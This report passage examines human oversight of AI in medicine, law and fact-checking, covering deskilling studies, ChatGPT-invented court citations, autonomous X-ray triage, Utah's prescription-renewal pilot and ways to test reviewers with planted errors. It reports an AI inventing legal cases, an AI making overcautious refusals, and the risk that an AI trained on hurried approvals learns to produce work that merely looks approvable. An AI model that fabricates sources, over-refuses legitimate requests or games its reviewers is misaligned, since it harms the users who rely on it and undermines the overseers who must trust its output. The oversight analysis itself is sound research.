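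*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, and it found no loss. The study followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
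|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range excludes a decline as large as the Polish study's main estimate. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but showed no clear lasting benefit after the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest growths, which a less careful doctor may miss first, so it does not completely contradict the Polish result. An editorial on a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also calls the evidence reassuring. It is therefore possible, but unproven, that using AI in colonoscopy causes a lasting loss of skill.

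### Invented cases in court

The data from courts covers only failures. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings containing material an AI made up, such as citations to nonexistent cases. The database had more than 500 entries by November 2025.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz, who had about 30 years' experience, used ChatGPT to research the reply. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the reply, without reading the cases it cited.

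Avianca's lawyers could not find several of those cases. The judge, Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the cases, and they submitted text that ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

Schwartz said that he had never used ChatGPT for legal research before and had not realised it could make up cases, so he had not become complacent through long experience of a reliable machine. He trusted an unreliable one from the start, whereas the middle-band hypothesis assumes that people watch such machines closely. LoDuca relied on a colleague without checking the work himself.

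A count of such cases can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. The number of recorded cases depends on at least four things, and very different values can produce the same total, as these invented figures show.

| AI-assisted filings | Drafts with an invented case | Share that lawyers catch before filing | Share of the rest that courts record | Recorded cases |
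|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 99% | 50% | 500 |
| 100,000 | 2% | 50% | 50% | 500 |

Lawyers are excellent checkers in the first row but miss half of the AI's fabrications in the second. A rising count is also ambiguous, because lawyers may be checking less, more of them may be using AI, or opponents and judges may have become better at spotting fake cases. Many entries involve people representing themselves, who have no professional licence to lose.

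The database does show that personal liability does not guarantee checking. Lawyers are responsible for the filings they sign, yet some still miss invented cases, the easiest AI errors to catch. They probably also miss citations to real cases that don't support the point being made, and those errors are less likely to lead to a sanction.

### Evidence from everyday use

The screening studies give less reason to worry that complacency does more harm at work than in short experiments, because radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it. But these programmes were carefully planned and their managers monitored the results, so a hospital that simply installs the same software may not do as well. The court cases show that people can check AI output very poorly when nobody has planned how to check it.

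None of these studies tests for a reversal. PRAIM came close, since the manufacturer updated its AI models three times during the study, but the researchers compared AI with no AI rather than one version with the next.

The retrospective study of MASAI's software found that a later version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. In an arrangement like MASAI's, where a single radiologist reads the scans with lower scores, the upgrade would halve the number of these cancers among those scans. More of them would be missed there only if the share that radiologists miss more than doubled. If radiologists already miss about 45% of such cancers, as a rough reading of PRAIM's figures might suggest, that share would have to reach about 90% or more.

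The newer version was no better at flagging interval cancers, giving 44.5% of them the top score compared with 45.0% with the older version. It improved at detecting cancers that radiologists were already finding. A hospital that upgraded might therefore save more work without finding many more of the cancers that radiologists miss.

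## When the evidence supports removing the human

In the MASAI trial, the AI's scores determined whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram. A hospital considering the bigger step from one reader to none needs to know how well the AI does on its own, which the trial did not measure.

### Weighing errors by harm

The evidence supports removing the human when the AI alone does less harm than either the person alone or the two together. To check this, an organisation has to test all three arrangements on the same cases, assess how much harm each error does, and add up the harm for each arrangement.

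The invented figures below are for 10,000 cases, with a grave error counting as 50 times as harmful as a minor one.

| Arrangement | Minor errors | Grave errors | All errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 300 | 4 | 304 | 500 |
| AI alone | 150 | 12 | 162 | 750 |
| Team | 120 | 10 | 130 | 620 |

The team makes the fewest errors, so a simple count would show complementarity. But it makes six more grave errors than the human alone and 180 fewer minor ones, so the human alone is the better choice if a grave error is more than 30 times as bad as a minor one. An organisation should decide how much worse a grave error is before it sees the results.

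Both baselines also have to be realistic. An AI that will talk to patients by itself should be scored on real conversations, not on written case summaries, where chatbots do much better. The human baseline should come from people doing the job under normal time pressure.

### Two ways out of a poor team

When a team of a human and an AI does badly, an organisation can remove the human or give the AI less of the task. The right choice depends on whether the human or the AI does better alone.

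In the earlier example, a supervisor left 20 of a machine's 100 failures uncorrected, while a person working alone would have failed 10 times. Removing the supervisor would leave all 100 uncorrected. So if a machine is worse than a person and people supervise it poorly, that is a reason to give the machine less to do. Automatic emergency braking takes this approach in cars.

The case for removing the human is strongest when an AI gives advice to people who perform worse than it does but can overrule it. Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors made this case for medicine in August 2026, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They argued that once an AI consistently outperforms doctors, it also outperforms doctors who use it, and that autonomous AI could be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

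The pooled experiments show the same pattern on average. But Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of the co-authors also have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. An average over many tasks also can't show whether a particular hospital's AI is better than its doctors at a particular job.

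### Dividing the cases

The AI can decide only the cases where it is confident and leave the rest to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this division on fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements, seeing for each one GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates to match how often such statements were true. Participants could search the web and earned money for correct answers.

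People did better than the AI only when its estimate was between about 33% and 69%. At 50%, the AI's answer would have been right half the time, while people were right 62% of the time. The researchers then tested several arrangements on about 2,000 new participants.

| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People who see the AI's estimate for every statement | 72.3% |
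| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements worked better than any arrangement that treated them all alike. For the statements left to people, seeing the AI's estimate made no measurable difference. Even the best statistical rule for combining people's judgements with the AI's would have scored only 75.3%.

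Agarwal and colleagues later estimated how a much better AI, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, would change these results. The AI alone scored 86.4%. People shown all its estimates would score 83.0%. The best division of statements between people and the AI would score 86.7%, with people deciding about 14% of them, so people would add less than half a point on this task. The estimate assumes that people respond to a given level of confidence in the same way whichever AI it comes from. If the middle-band hypothesis is right, that assumption is false, so the predicted rise in people's scores is not evidence against a reversal.

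Dividing cases also means that people don't see the AI's confident mistakes. In the projection for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 13 statements in 100 would still get the wrong answer, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that people would never look at eight or nine of those 13. Some of the apparent mistakes would be errors in the database, not the AI's answers, as were 12 of 20 that the researchers checked by hand.

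An AI's confidence is not enough to decide who should handle a case, since Peng and colleagues showed that even near-certainty does not make it safe to defer to one party. Suppose an AI is confident in half of all cases and gets 95% of them right, but people would get all of them right. In the other half, the AI gets 60% right and people get 50%. Letting the AI decide only where it is confident gives an accuracy of 72.5%, below both people alone (75%) and the AI alone (77.5%). Letting people decide those cases and the AI decide the rest gives 80%. An organisation therefore needs to know how well people do on the cases it plans to take away from them.

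It also needs to keep checking those cases. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) sets out a method that automates as many answers as possible while using expert checks to cap the error rate among the automated answers. Such checks take a lot of work when errors are rare. If experts examine 300 randomly chosen answers and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without a mistake.

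### Where people have stepped aside

Waymo's driverless taxis operate only within set areas, and remote staff can advise a car when its software can't resolve a situation. When California barred the taxis from freeways but left them on city streets, it limited where the software drove without putting a driver back in the car.

Some companies sell software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Oxipit says its product, ChestLink, could handle 15% to 40% of a hospital's daily chest X-ray reports by covering only the images it classifies as normal with high confidence. Before a hospital starts using ChestLink, Oxipit runs it on that hospital's past X-rays. This tests the AI alone on the hospital's own patients, but comparing its results with the old reports won't reveal problems that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

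Hospitals can also run a *silent trial*, in which the AI processes new cases but nobody sees its output. Storey, Chung and colleagues did this for a year at five British hospital sites, with a different company's software (*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, 2026). The AI labelled 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays normal. Experts who reviewed its disagreements with radiologists' reports found 31 clinically significant misses. That is 0.05% of all the X-rays, but about 1 in 400 of those labelled normal, the ones a hospital would stop checking or check later. To judge whether that is acceptable, the hospital would also need to know how many problems radiologists miss in such images.

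In 2024 RSNA reported that a Danish team led by Louis Plesner had found AI could have handled more than 20% of all chest X-rays at a hospital by itself, with fewer clinically relevant errors than in existing practice. Plesner still wanted a trial in live use before widespread adoption. A hospital would also need to compare how serious the errors were, since fewer errors could still do more harm.

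The boldest plan is in Utah, where Doctronic's AI has been renewing prescriptions since January 2026. It can renew about 190 common drugs for patients who already take them, but not controlled substances, injections or drugs that need routine laboratory tests. During the first phase, a doctor must approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Sources differ on what happens next. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says doctors review renewals live for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, doctors will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third.

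The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor had doubts, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The second doctor apparently saw only renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun its own review.

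Doctors considered 31% of the AI's refusals too cautious, and one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more. Whether it should depends on the harm each kind of error causes, because approving more would reduce delays but might let through more unsafe renewals. A review of 250 cases could also miss rare errors, since the true rate of dangerous renewals could be as high as 1.2% even if doctors found none.

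Utah has no figure for how often people make mistakes when they renew the same drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little review of each patient. The realistic human baseline is therefore lower than the performance of a careful doctor with full records. The memo also proposes dropping one class of heart drugs from the list and requiring doctor visits for patients on certain blood thinners.

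In April, Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. The state has since approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

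### Reasons to keep people anyway

An organisation may want people involved even if they make its decisions somewhat less accurate, partly because somebody has to answer for mistakes. Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. Utah's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the limit for prescription renewals. These changes would make the company accountable without involving a doctor in every decision, and may work better than blaming a hurried reviewer for the machine's errors.

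People also need a way to challenge decisions about them. This requires a person who will listen to their objections and can change the outcome, but that person can step in after the decision and doesn't have to approve every case. European data protection law gives people a right to such human intervention in many significant automated decisions.

One faulty software update can also cause an AI to make the same mistake in every clinic on the same day, whereas a thousand doctors make different mistakes. Checking a sample is a reasonable defence. If an update makes 100 of 10,000 renewals wrong, a reviewer who checks one in ten will see about ten of the errors, enough to notice a pattern. But the same sample would miss an isolated error nine times out of ten.

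Some people will try to fool an AI that hands out something valuable. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, although the office thought safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. A doctor can stop such an attack only by seeing evidence the attacker hasn't touched, such as pharmacy records. A doctor who reads only the AI's summary of a false story may well approve the request too.

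Keeping people as reviewers may not preserve the skills they would need to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI erodes the attention and expertise that supervision requires. The colonoscopy studies have produced conflicting results on whether skill fades, but if it does, people need regular practice without the AI, which the paper recommends. It also warns that if developers train an AI on the approvals of tired reviewers, the AI may learn to produce work that is easy to approve without careful checking.

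Ben Green objects to required oversight more fundamentally. In a 2022 paper, he examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, so the promise of oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable and shifts blame to front-line staff. He would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the proposed oversight works. The bail study in which most judges did worse than the risk score supports his doubts. But in the Los Angeles court experiment, reviewers using AI did at least as well as the AI alone, which shows that people can sometimes oversee it well. Green's argument is therefore strongest against rules that require a human without requiring evidence that the human can do the job.

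Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price pointed out in a 2023 article that a human in the loop may be there to correct errors, keep a service running when the machine fails, give reasons, treat people with dignity, bear responsibility or slow a process down. Catching few errors disqualifies someone from correcting them but matters little if their role is to explain decisions to patients. Some roles also conflict. For example, a reviewer whose employer expects fast approvals can't also slow the process down.

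### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it.

Being aware of the risk offers limited protection. Warnings did not prevent the crashes in Volvo's test-track experiments, and training did not stop doctors in Pakistan from following planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that the rules describe what overseers should be able to do, with little consideration of whether they realistically can.

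Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is identifying people remotely from features such as their faces, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people who approve each decision, people who watch and step in for exceptions, and people who set goals and review overall results. It recommends combining these roles according to the stakes, with a person approving each decision that is high-value or affects vulnerable groups.

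An EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to a July 2026 report in the National Law Review.

Under a 2016 US statute, software that advises doctors can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on them. Software can meet this condition even if few doctors check its recommendations. In 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cited automation bias as a concern, particularly in urgent decisions that leave doctors little time to check. The agency loosened parts of that guidance in January 2026. Utah waived its own legal requirements for its prescription pilot, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according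 to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Testing the reviewers

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements for AI agents that have shown themselves reliable. But a good record under supervision can mislead, because reviewers may have corrected the agent's mistakes or failed to notice them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a log of approvals and rejections looks the same whether people reviewed the work or rubber-stamped it. The 91% agreement rate in Utah has this weakness.

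An organisation can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors among real cases. Airports do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Utah could slip unsafe renewals for fictitious patients into the doctors' queue and block any they approved from reaching a pharmacy.

Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors. Their catch rate is about 90%, but with so small a sample it could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. If the AI makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, the reviewers would leave about 20 uncorrected, and plausibly between 7 and 44. The test should also count how often reviewers overturn correct answers. If they wrongly overturn 2% of the other 9,800 cases, they add 196 errors, for a total of about 216, more than the 200 the AI would have made alone.

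Even convincing planted errors can keep reviewers more alert than usual. If they do, the measured catch rate will hold only while the planting continues. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error should get a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the results to judge staff.

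Carmakers can't safely introduce dangerous failures on public roads. They could stage them on a test track, but showing that drivers of a partly automated car catch 99.9% of failures, the rate they might need in the worst case, would take about 3,000 staged failures with no misses. Drivers who met failures that often would probably watch the road far more closely than owners do.
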